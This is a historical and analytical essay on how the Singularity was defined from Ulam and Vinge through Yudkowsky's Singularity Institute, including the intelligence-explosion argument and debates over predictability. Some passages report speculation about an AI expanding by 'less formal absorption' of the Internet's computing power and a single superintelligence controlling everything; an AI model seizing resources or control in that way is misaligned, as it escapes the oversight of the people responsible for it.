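# The Singularity: how it was defined in the early 2000s, the intelligence-explosion argument, and how it was explained to general readers

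## Where the word came from and who used it by 2000

The Singularity is a predicted turning point in history when technology produces minds smarter than any human's, and those minds take over invention from people. The new minds might be artificial intelligences (AIs) or enhanced human brains. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist in San Diego, named the idea in the early 1980s. By 2000 a small group of programmers and writers, most of them American, had adopted it. Some of them predicted that the Singularity would happen, and others advocated it.

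The people who used the word did not agree on what it meant. For some, it meant only the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. Others meant the point past which nobody can predict the future, or a period of technological progress too fast for ordinary life to absorb. Many people held all three views at once, which is consistent as long as they state none of them strongly. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of progress to the 2040s to predict what life will be like then cannot also claim that nobody can predict that far ahead.

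### The mathematical and physical meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, often because its values grow without limit near it. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but at x = 0 the formula gives no value. The singularity is at a definite place, a finite distance from any other value of x.

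A curve of technological progress contains a singularity in the mathematician's sense only if it climbs to infinity by a finite date. An exponential curve never does, however steep it becomes. The function 2^t, for example, doubles every time t increases by one and reaches a 31-digit number at t = 100, but its value is finite at every t.

The best-known singularity in physics lies at the centre of a black hole, where Einstein's general theory of relativity gives infinite density and infinite curvature of space-time. Physicists mostly take those infinities as a sign that the theory doesn't apply under such extreme conditions. In a passage that *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the idea of the Singularity from 2000, compared this breakdown of physics with the breakdown of "our model of the future" once that future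 contains smarter-than-human minds. The analogy doesn't require anything to become infinite, only that the model fails to describe events that still take place.

### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

The earliest known use of the word to describe human history is in one sentence by Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

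Ulam's sentence is weak evidence that von Neumann used the word. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of the two men chose the word. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written a first draft of the piece in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). Vinge (1993), quoting the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which goes further than Ulam's account.

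Both mathematicians would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function has no single tendency. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. It grows towards infinity as z approaches 0 through positive numbers, falls towards 0 as z approaches through negative numbers, and comes arbitrarily close to any value near z = 0 in the complex plane. A page later Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are already known, but it cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. So Ulam probably had the technical sense in mind, which would make his sentence as much about extrapolation failing as about speed.

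Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good published the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, but he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used the word "singularity" in connection with such machines. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. There, it occurred to him that if people ever built an intelligence equal to their own, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable.

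Vinge turned the idea into a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he compared the Singularity to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", so in print the metaphor began with physics. He also complained that writers like himself who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

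Ten years later he set out the idea at length for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. The abstract gave humanity thirty years to acquire the means of creating superhuman intelligence and went on: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge named four ways of getting there:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
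- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer grows so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his confidence on hardware's steady improvement. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year; he afterwards changed the interval to two years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years making promises about the next thirty.

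Vinge admitted that the estimate behind those years was shaky. He reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, where most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that in that case the Singularity might never happen, because hardware would level off at a very high point without producing superhuman intelligence.

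He spent much of the paper on reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, which he called "intelligence amplification". He expected this to be easier than AI because it could build on a working human mind. Some of his proposals were modest, like admitting teams of one human and one computer to chess tournaments. Others involved brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between the nervous system and a machine. He reckoned that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require placing an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

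Vinge held that superhuman minds were the essence of the Singularity, however they came about. Without them he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches". This distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress going very fast.

The paper's copyright notice let anyone copy the whole text in any medium, NASA kept it on a public server, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. In January 1995 *Wired* published an interview, now in a collection of predictions at Elon University, in which Vinge explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

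### Who was using the word

Science-fiction readers met the word first, and its meaning began to change almost at once. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed by trying to keep up. The quoted passage doesn't mention superhuman minds. By 1994 the word was familiar enough to be mocked. A writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete. Vinge had a large following. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won the Hugo, the award that science-fiction fans vote on, and its successor, *A Deepness in the Sky*, won it again in 2000. Jayme Lynn Blaschke interviewed him soon afterwards and apologized when asking the first question, because every interviewer asked Vinge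 to explain the singularity.

Most of the people who argued about the Singularity as a real prospect were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The Extropians were an early organised transhumanist group, named after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) reported on a gathering of Extropians in an apartment in Culver City, California, and described the movement as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. Its leader was Max More, a 30-year-old philosopher from Bristol. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) wrote that members wanted to extend life, raise intelligence, leave the planet and develop AI.

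These discussions also often included two other technologies, molecular nanotechnology and brain emulation. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986), means building things to atomic precision with machines the size of molecules. Brain emulation, then informally called "uploading", means copying a mind into a computer. In a list of frequently asked questions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described it as scanning the connections between a brain's neurons and then running the same computations on a machine. An uploaded mind could in principle run faster than the original, so uploading was seen as another way to create smarter-than-human intelligence.

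These circles were small. *The Subculture*, a history of the period, puts the Extropians at a couple of hundred people around 1990, when More and his friend Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. More, writing to the newsletter Roots of Progress, recalled that two graduate students had started the organisation with no money. The magazine reached more people, with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the movement.

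The Extropians talked by email, on a list that dated from 1991. The list could be very lively, but Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, passed on a count of 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet spell in the early summer of 1994. Much of what the first subscribers wrote is gone. In an exchange with Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, a fellow subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, recalled that the list had once been for paying members only, that the rules forbade copying posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. The record of exactly when the Extropians took up Vinge's word, and in which sense, is therefore incomplete.

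In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited written criticism of Vinge's version of the Singularity, because he thought conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names all 34 people on his list, including Good, Drexler, Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. It is about as close as anyone came to a complete list of the people then thinking seriously about the subject. Thirteen people on it sent comments, Vinge replied, and in September the argument moved to the Extropians mailing list for two weeks.

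Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and music synthesisers, was not on the list, but *The Extropian Creed* counts him among the well-known names behind the movement. He had a commercial publisher, while most of the others shared their ideas on a mailing list. He came to the subject through long-term trends in computing power, which he presented in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he later used the word in the title of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

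### The Singularitarians and their institute

An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of the Singularity. In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer and writer who was then 19, narrowed the term to people who worked to bring the Singularity about. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a new email list for people who wanted this to happen "as fast as possible". Vinge probably would not have fit the narrower meaning, since he had written that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing such events from a thousand years away.

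The list was a reaction to the Extropians. Yudkowsky passed on complaints that their discussions lacked practical plans, people with resources and quality control. He approved each subscriber personally, and members had to contribute time, brains, influence or money. Brains were already plentiful, so he was willing to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. The rules barred philosophy and ethics, though a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or suggest a principle worth popularising. They also barred debate over whether a future was desirable in principle, which people could take back to the Extropians.

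On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent out *The Plan to Singularity*, which sketched a complete path to the event, and declared, "I intend to spend my life making it real." Another mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how radical a technology a person can consider calmly. The list was for people already familiar with the subject, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics. The same message announced the subscribers' first live chat, on a server borrowed from the Extropy Institute.

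The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came out of the same small community. Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). Its stated purpose, according to Timelines, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of his January plan obsolete, partly because the Institute now existed and partly because his ideas about AI had changed.

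The Institute could not accept donations until it obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told prospective donors that it was studying "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. The Institute had committed its work to the first of Vinge's four routes.

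## The definition as smarter-than-human intelligence

The Singularity Institute used the narrowest of the three meanings. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written almost seven months before the Institute existed, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". He kept this definition in the Institute's documents. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length account of how to give an AI benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) added that the Singularity would end an era of "strictly human intelligence" that had lasted about fifty thousand years.

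The definition requires only smarter-than-human intelligence, not a particular pace of progress or an unpredictable result. The intelligence doesn't have to be a machine, so one person with a surgically improved brain would satisfy the definition.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that greater-than-human intelligence must involve better hardware and "not just a new personal philosophy". He wanted to exclude mystics, so he offered a simple test in which anything done by pressing a button is technology and anything done by chanting a spell is magic. The hardware rule fits brain surgery better than it fits seed AI, which is supposed to get smarter largely by rewriting its software. Seed AI meets the rule only if moving from neurons to silicon counts as the hardware improvement. Yudkowsky was less strict about the definition itself. He accepted people who defined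 the Singularity by accelerating progress as fellow Singularitarians, because he thought they should probably divide their efforts in about the same way.

### Several routes to one event

The Institute gave its reasons for the definition on a web page, *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The date comes from a blogger's copy. The text is older, since it gives the current speed of computer chips as 2 GHz, which Intel reached in 2001. *Singularity paper*, a draft page on the LessWrong Wiki, lists *What is the Singularity?* among the writings of Yudkowsky, who founded the site.

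The page names five technologies that could produce a smarter-than-human mind: AI, direct brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering and brain emulation. Yudkowsky left out computer networks that "wake up" by themselves, which Vinge had included in his 1993 list. He called the technologies independent, and any one of them would suffice if it became sophisticated enough.

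The chance that at least one of the five succeeds depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose each had a 20% chance of success by some date. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If all five depended on the same discovery, it would stay at 20%. The real case is somewhere in between. Emulation, interfaces and augmentation all require detailed knowledge of how brains work, so slow progress in neuroscience would delay all three. Emulation also needs very powerful computers.

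Yudkowsky did not expect the technologies to arrive together. In *The Plan to Singularity* he guessed when each would come if the world continued at its current rate and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's guess in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking minds to computers | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
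| Uploading | 2040 |

He called these best guesses. The dates for enhanced adults and headbands passed without either appearing. Of the technologies in the table, only AI has since come close to human ability in many fields.

### Faster and bigger minds

Yudkowsky distinguished faster, bigger and better minds. Speed was the easiest to put into numbers. Signals travel along the fastest human neurons at 150 metres per second, and light travels two million times faster. Most neurons can fire no more than 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz chip ticks two billion times a second, ten million times as often. From these ratios he concluded that a millionfold speedup in thinking should be physically possible "at the very least".

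A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in 31.6 seconds (the page gives 31). Socrates was born around 470 BC, roughly 2,470 years before Yudkowsky wrote. The faster mind would experience that many years in about 21.7 hours, which matches the page's "under twenty-two hours".

The arithmetic is right, but it compares the parts of a brain and a computer without counting how many parts each has. A chip of that time did a few operations per tick, whereas the brain's hundred trillion or so synapses all work at once. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used 10^14 synapses at 200 Hz as an upper estimate of the brain's capacity. That comes to 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which he rounded up to 10^17. A 2 GHz chip doing one operation per tick performs 2 × 10^9 per second. The whole brain was therefore ten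 million times faster than the chip, even though the chip's clock was ten million times faster than a neuron. On these figures, one such chip would have needed about 116 days to emulate a second of human thought, and running a whole mind at a million times human speed would have required ten trillion chips.

Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote that the brain had an enormous amount of brute computational force compared with the computers of the day. The 200 Hz figure shows that neurons are far below the physical limit on how fast a mind could run. It doesn't help estimate when anyone could build a fast mind, or whether that mind would think better than a person.

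The Socrates figure is only the time one mind would need to do 2,470 years of thinking. The science and philosophy of that period came from a great many people, who argued with each other and did experiments. A fast mind would still have to wait for experiments that run at ordinary speed. Growing a cell culture for a week would mean waiting about 19,000 subjective years.

Yudkowsky compared how fast evolution enlarged the brain with how fast the computer industry improved computers. Evolution took five million years to triple the brain's capacity and enlarge the prefrontal cortex sixfold. He quoted a doubling time of eighteen months for Moore's law, and at that rate a tripling takes about two years and five months.

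He also argued that an AI would not have to wait for better chips. It could expand by the "purchase, rental, or less formal absorption" of much of the Internet's computing power, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times what it had started with. This was his reply to people who expected a gap of a few years between the first human-level AI and one that was two or four times as fast. The reply depends on the first human-level AI running on a small share of the world's computers. If its developers needed a large share to build and run it, much less would be left to absorb.

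More hardware may not mean more intelligence. Elephants and sperm whales have much larger brains than people. Yudkowsky thought extra computing power might make an existing human brain smarter, but said nobody knew.

### Better minds

In *What is the Singularity?*, Yudkowsky called better minds "the real heart of the Singularity", and also the hardest part to discuss. Anyone can see that a transistor is faster than a neuron, but comparing two designs for a mind requires a theory of what minds do. He had written one in another paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which suggested specific improvements on human intelligence, but he said the page had no room for it. He suspected that people talked about faster and bigger brains mainly because these were easier to picture.

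His glossary in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defines "weak superintelligence" as human thought at enormously higher speed, and "strong superintelligence" as a mind that differs from a human's the way a human's differs from that of a chimpanzee, a dog, or "possibly a rock". Speeding up a chimpanzee's brain a millionfold would not produce a human mind, let alone a strong superintelligence.

Yudkowsky used the chimpanzee as his main evidence that better minds are possible without enormous hardware. Human brains are three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with prefrontal areas six times as large, yet by the figure he used, the two species' DNA is 98.4% similar. The remaining 1.6% of 3 billion base pairs is 48 million. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 96 million bits, or 12 million bytes. Yudkowsky concluded that "at most"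 12 million bytes of extra software turns a chimpanzee into a human.

"At most" is too strong, because 12 million bytes covers the changed letters but not their positions. If the changes were scattered at random, listing them with their positions would take roughly 54 million bytes. The percentage also leaves out stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. But many of the differences probably have no effect on the brain, so the part that matters for intelligence could be far smaller than 12 million bytes.

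These corrections barely change the order of magnitude, and the figure still suggests that a fairly small change to an ape brain was enough to produce science and cities. But the change only works on top of everything apes and humans share. The whole genome takes up about 750 million bytes by the same count, and a human also needs a body and years of learning from other people. The 12 million bytes are therefore a poor guide to how long a program for an artificial mind would be, and no guide to how hard it would be to find the right program.

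Yudkowsky also argued that the intervals between large developments in human ancestry seemed to get shorter, and he saw no sign that smarter brains had become harder to evolve. The shorter intervals are weak evidence about difficulty, since stronger selection for intelligence could also have caused them.

### Why one smarter mind would be enough

The page describes a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones, but Yudkowsky did not include this loop in his definition. He wrote that "one mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity", even if that mind never improved itself and thought no faster than a person.

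Yudkowsky's reason was that every earlier change in history had happened with the same kind of mind. Human brains have not changed since the fifteenth century, so all the progress since then took place within one level of intelligence. A smarter mind would be the first departure from that level since modern humans appeared. He expected the self-improvement loop to follow, and compared the first such mind to a pebble that starts an avalanche.

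Under this definition, the Singularity happens when an intelligence smarter than humans is created, even if it cannot design a better one. A program that rewrote itself a thousand times without surpassing human intelligence would not qualify.

The weakness of this definition is that one smarter mind may not matter much by itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* also has a category for minds that exceed human ability by about as much as Einstein exceeded the average person. One such mind might make great discoveries, as Einstein did, and leave most of human life as it was. In the glossary, Yudkowsky called the arrival of a smarter-than-human mind the most important line in history, but to justify this he needed either a much bigger gap in intelligence or the feedback loop that he had left out.

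The Institute later merged the two ideas. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published under the Institute's present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "the Singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Under that usage, a smarter-than-human mind that never improved itself would no longer count as the Singularity.

### Two rival definitions among the Singularitarians

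Yudkowsky used a second definition in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "old definition". He wrote that Singularitarians were instead pursuing a transhuman mind powerful enough to avert disaster and "take the next step into the future". A brilliant AI on a disconnected computer would meet the old definition but fall short of this goal.

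He added power because he was afraid of nanotechnology. He thought it would probably lead to a war that could destroy all life on Earth, and that the most likely date for the war was 2010 or earlier. He therefore wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. Smarter-than-human intelligence would help only if it arrived in time and had the power to act.

Gordon Worley, another Singularitarian, gave a different definition in *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated list of questions and answers from about 2001. He described the Singularity as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast". He extrapolated from the shrinking time between advances. Language took millions of years to develop, the printing press a few more millennia, digital computers a few centuries and the Internet a couple of decades, so he reasoned that progress should eventually take no time at all. He then gave a feedback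 argument about an AI that designs ever faster processors. He also called the Singularity a turning point in the history of the universe and a horizon that people can approach.

The same events could count as the Singularity under the Institute's definition but not under Worley's. Suppose an AI clearly smarter than any human appears, and technology then advances ten times as fast as before. By the Institute's definition, the Singularity would have happened. By Worley's opening definition, it would not happen unless the rate of progress actually became infinite, though his remark about a turning point would allow these events to count. Readers could easily have missed the conflict, since he explained the infinite rate using an AI and recommended Yudkowsky's writings for further detail. He offered the FAQ to readers of the Foresight Institute's news site as "a good place to start", whether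 or not they were transhumanists, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularitarian FAQ*.

Yudkowsky had already objected to this sort of mixture. In a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, which he reposted to the Extropians in July 2001, he wrote that infinity had entered the idea twice, first through the mathematical origin of the word "singularity" and again when people began to use the word for any graph of the future that reached infinity. His example was a curve of world population that fitted the data well and went to infinity in 2029. The curve had nothing to do with intelligence, but people confused it with Vinge's idea. He admitted that he had half-seriously speculated about infinite progress himself.

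His correction did not settle what the word meant, even among people who knew him. In the same discussion on the Extropians' list, one subscriber reported that Yudkowsky defined it as the moment when AI exceeds the intelligence of the smartest humans, a definition that left out enhanced people.

### Is there a clear threshold?

"Smarter than human" marks a clear threshold if intelligence is a single quantity, like height. Yudkowsky's glossary often treats intelligence this way. For example, he suggests reserving "transhuman" for minds with three or four times human capacity, and "superintelligence" for those with a hundred or a thousand times as much.

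If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, comparing two minds gives a clear result only when one is at least as good as the other at all of them. Otherwise the result depends on how much each ability counts. For example, a machine that scores 95 in mathematics and 60 in vision ties with a person who scores 70 and 85 if the two abilities count equally. The machine is smarter if mathematics counts slightly more, and the person is smarter if vision does.

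The AI models of 2026 have this kind of uneven profile. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that should be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They contrasted the models' failures with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and computer-checked, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

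The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used a much harder standard, which required a model to answer each of the four questions in a group correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this standard. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers from the 18 models. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects.

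Four people tried one question from each group, without a calculator or other software, and got 90.8% right. That is lower than the best models' single-try scores, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers wrote the questions to make earlier models fail, which counts against the models, and kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which favours the people. They also never asked anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

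For the definition, the more useful result is that people and models found different questions hard. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best at vision and worst at mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best at mathematics and worst at vision. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. Yudkowsky's vocabulary from 2001 has no good word for a model that programs at gold-medal level but miscounts mugs. He used "prehuman" for AIs below human ability, including those "missing key facets of cognition", and "transhuman" for those well above it.

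Some definitions require superiority at everything. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quoted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities" of any person. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". This standard is clear but very strict. A machine that outperformed every scientist would still fail it if it were worse than most people at a simple task, such as counting the keys on a ring. Requiring superiority at just one task would be far too lenient, since a pocket calculator is already better than people at arithmetic.

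A more practical test would cover only the abilities that make the event important. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and a machine better at it than people could build its own successors even if it had poor eyesight. But this test makes the feedback loop part of the definition again, and Yudkowsky had deliberately left it out. His goal-definition in the *Plan* avoids ranking abilities because it depends on whether a transhuman has the power to prevent a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide what counts as a transhuman.

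Greater intelligence is easier to recognise when the gap is large. People can tell that a human is smarter than a chimpanzee without comparing separate abilities, and a strong superintelligence would be just as easy to identify. The definition is much less useful while machines are overtaking people in one ability after another, because informed people can then disagree about whether the Singularity has already happened.

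## The definition as a limit on prediction

The second definition places the Singularity at the point where people's forecasts stop working. Vinge, who combined it with the first, justified the name in his 1993 paper by calling the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In 2007, Yudkowsky named this view the "event horizon" and distinguished it from two other schools.

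Vinge never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. People's models of the future assume that the actors in it will think about as well as people do.
2. After the Singularity, minds smarter than people will shape events.
3. To know what such a mind would do, a forecaster would have to be as smart as it is.
4. So people's models of the future fail beyond that point.

The first premise is true of nearly every forecast. An economist who projects wages for 2050 usually assumes that people will still invent machines, run firms and sign contracts.

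The second premise requires the new minds to have influence, which intelligence doesn't guarantee. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He also argued that people and bacteria could each reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth. If superintelligent machines had little interest in what people want, parts of human life might stay as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that such machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star. But he worried that some "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind.

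Most of the dispute has been about the third premise, which Vinge first met as a practical difficulty in writing fiction.

### A problem for novelists

In March 1966, the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. Readers can follow the chimpanzee's thinking because they are as intelligent as it is. Vinge then tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. The editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

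A novelist has to think up a superhuman character's plans and dialogue. The novelist can cheat by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, and by arranging for the plan to work. But this only portrays a human mind running fast, and doesn't help the novelist portray a mind that has ideas no human would have.

By 1993 Vinge thought the difficulty had spread to everyone who wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to get the technology right. He wrote that these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their careful extrapolations now put it in the near future, so even empires within the solar system seemed beyond what they could predict.

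Science fiction writers can get around this limit by keeping superhuman minds offstage, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes, or by inventing a reason why they never appear. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge divided the galaxy into zones, and in the "Slow Zone" technical progress levels off within a few hundred years. He set *A Deepness in the Sky* about 30,000 years earlier, before computers become sentient. He told Salon (1999) that the pace of real events had forced him to make this change. In the early 1960s, he said, a writer could easily have ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years.

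This experience is good evidence that people can't describe a superhuman mind's thoughts in detail. But a forecaster doesn't need that much detail. Knowing roughly what such minds will achieve may be enough.

### Strong and weak versions

In its strong form, the conclusion that people's models fail means that nobody can predict anything about a world shaped by smarter minds. A weaker reading is that such a world will be stranger, and harder to forecast, than the futures people usually describe.

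Vinge at different times made the strong claim that what lies beyond the Singularity is unknowable and the weaker claim that it is harder to predict. In a 1995 interview, which Elon University excerpts, he called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". In 1998 he wrote only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described what lay beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Even the 1993 paper contains predictions that the strong claim would rule out, since Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange information much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

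Chess shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose a club player rated 1,600 plays a grandmaster rated 2,600. The standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw counts as a half. For a difference of 1,000 points, the expected score is 0.997, so the club player can be almost certain of losing.

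The club player can't predict how they will lose. If they had an independent 50% chance of guessing each of the grandmaster's moves, their chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. In this sense, the third premise is correct. Anyone who could always name the grandmaster's next move could play those moves and be as strong as the grandmaster.

The third premise holds for exact actions but not for results. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were far weaker players than Kasparov. They could not have predicted its exact moves, but they had good reason to expect strong ones.

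Predicting the result of a chess game depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. If the grandmaster had secretly decided to let the club player win, the formula would be useless. People know the rules and aim of chess, but they may not know the aims of a superhuman mind. The example therefore refutes the strong claim only when a forecaster knows something about the mind's goals, or about limits that apply whatever its goals are.

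### The 1998 discussion

The commentators whom Hanson brought together in 1998 objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge noticed that they differed from his usual audiences, who mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. Hanson's commentators tended to accept that this was possible.

Nielsen asked what "unknowable" meant. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability. A future is completely unpredictable only if a forecaster has no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, so even ruling out some outcomes is a prediction.

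Physics rules out many conceivable technologies, so people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what it will be. Special relativity makes faster-than-light communication very unlikely, because it would allow messages to be sent into the past. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions. Nielsen admitted that such limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure how much anyone could say about social and political institutions.

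Bostrom thought values might make some prediction possible. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds want. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world fit its values. On this view, a forecaster should ask what the most influential people will value when they build it. He called this the "track hypothesis", because each set of values would put the future on a track towards a particular end state.

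Bostrom saw two limits to the hypothesis. It might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, and people might know what the end state was without being able to imagine living in it. The hypothesis also assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could leave it with unintended ones, making the builders' values a poor guide to the outcome.

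Hanson used economics and natural selection to make predictions about groups without having to understand the individuals. For example, he argued that a smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises the world's output once but does not by itself make output grow faster afterwards. Natural selection also allows predictions of this kind. Suppose one superhuman mind in a million copies itself and its copies do the same, so that their number doubles every year, while the other minds neither multiply nor die. After 20 years the copies are just over half the population.

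The forecast requires that nobody stop the copying. Bostrom agreed that competing agents would be partly predictable from economics, but suspected there might not be many independent agents. Yudkowsky objected more radically, writing that people's expectations rest on evolution, large-scale physics and game theory, and that "none of these principles survive" superintelligence. A single mind in control of everything would not have to compete, so Hanson's tools would be much less useful for predicting its behavior.

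Yudkowsky did not keep to the strong claim either. In the same essay he argued that the Singularity was good, because superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. That is a very optimistic prediction about how superhuman minds will behave. Bostrom had noticed the general problem that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, there is no reason to steer towards one version of it over another.

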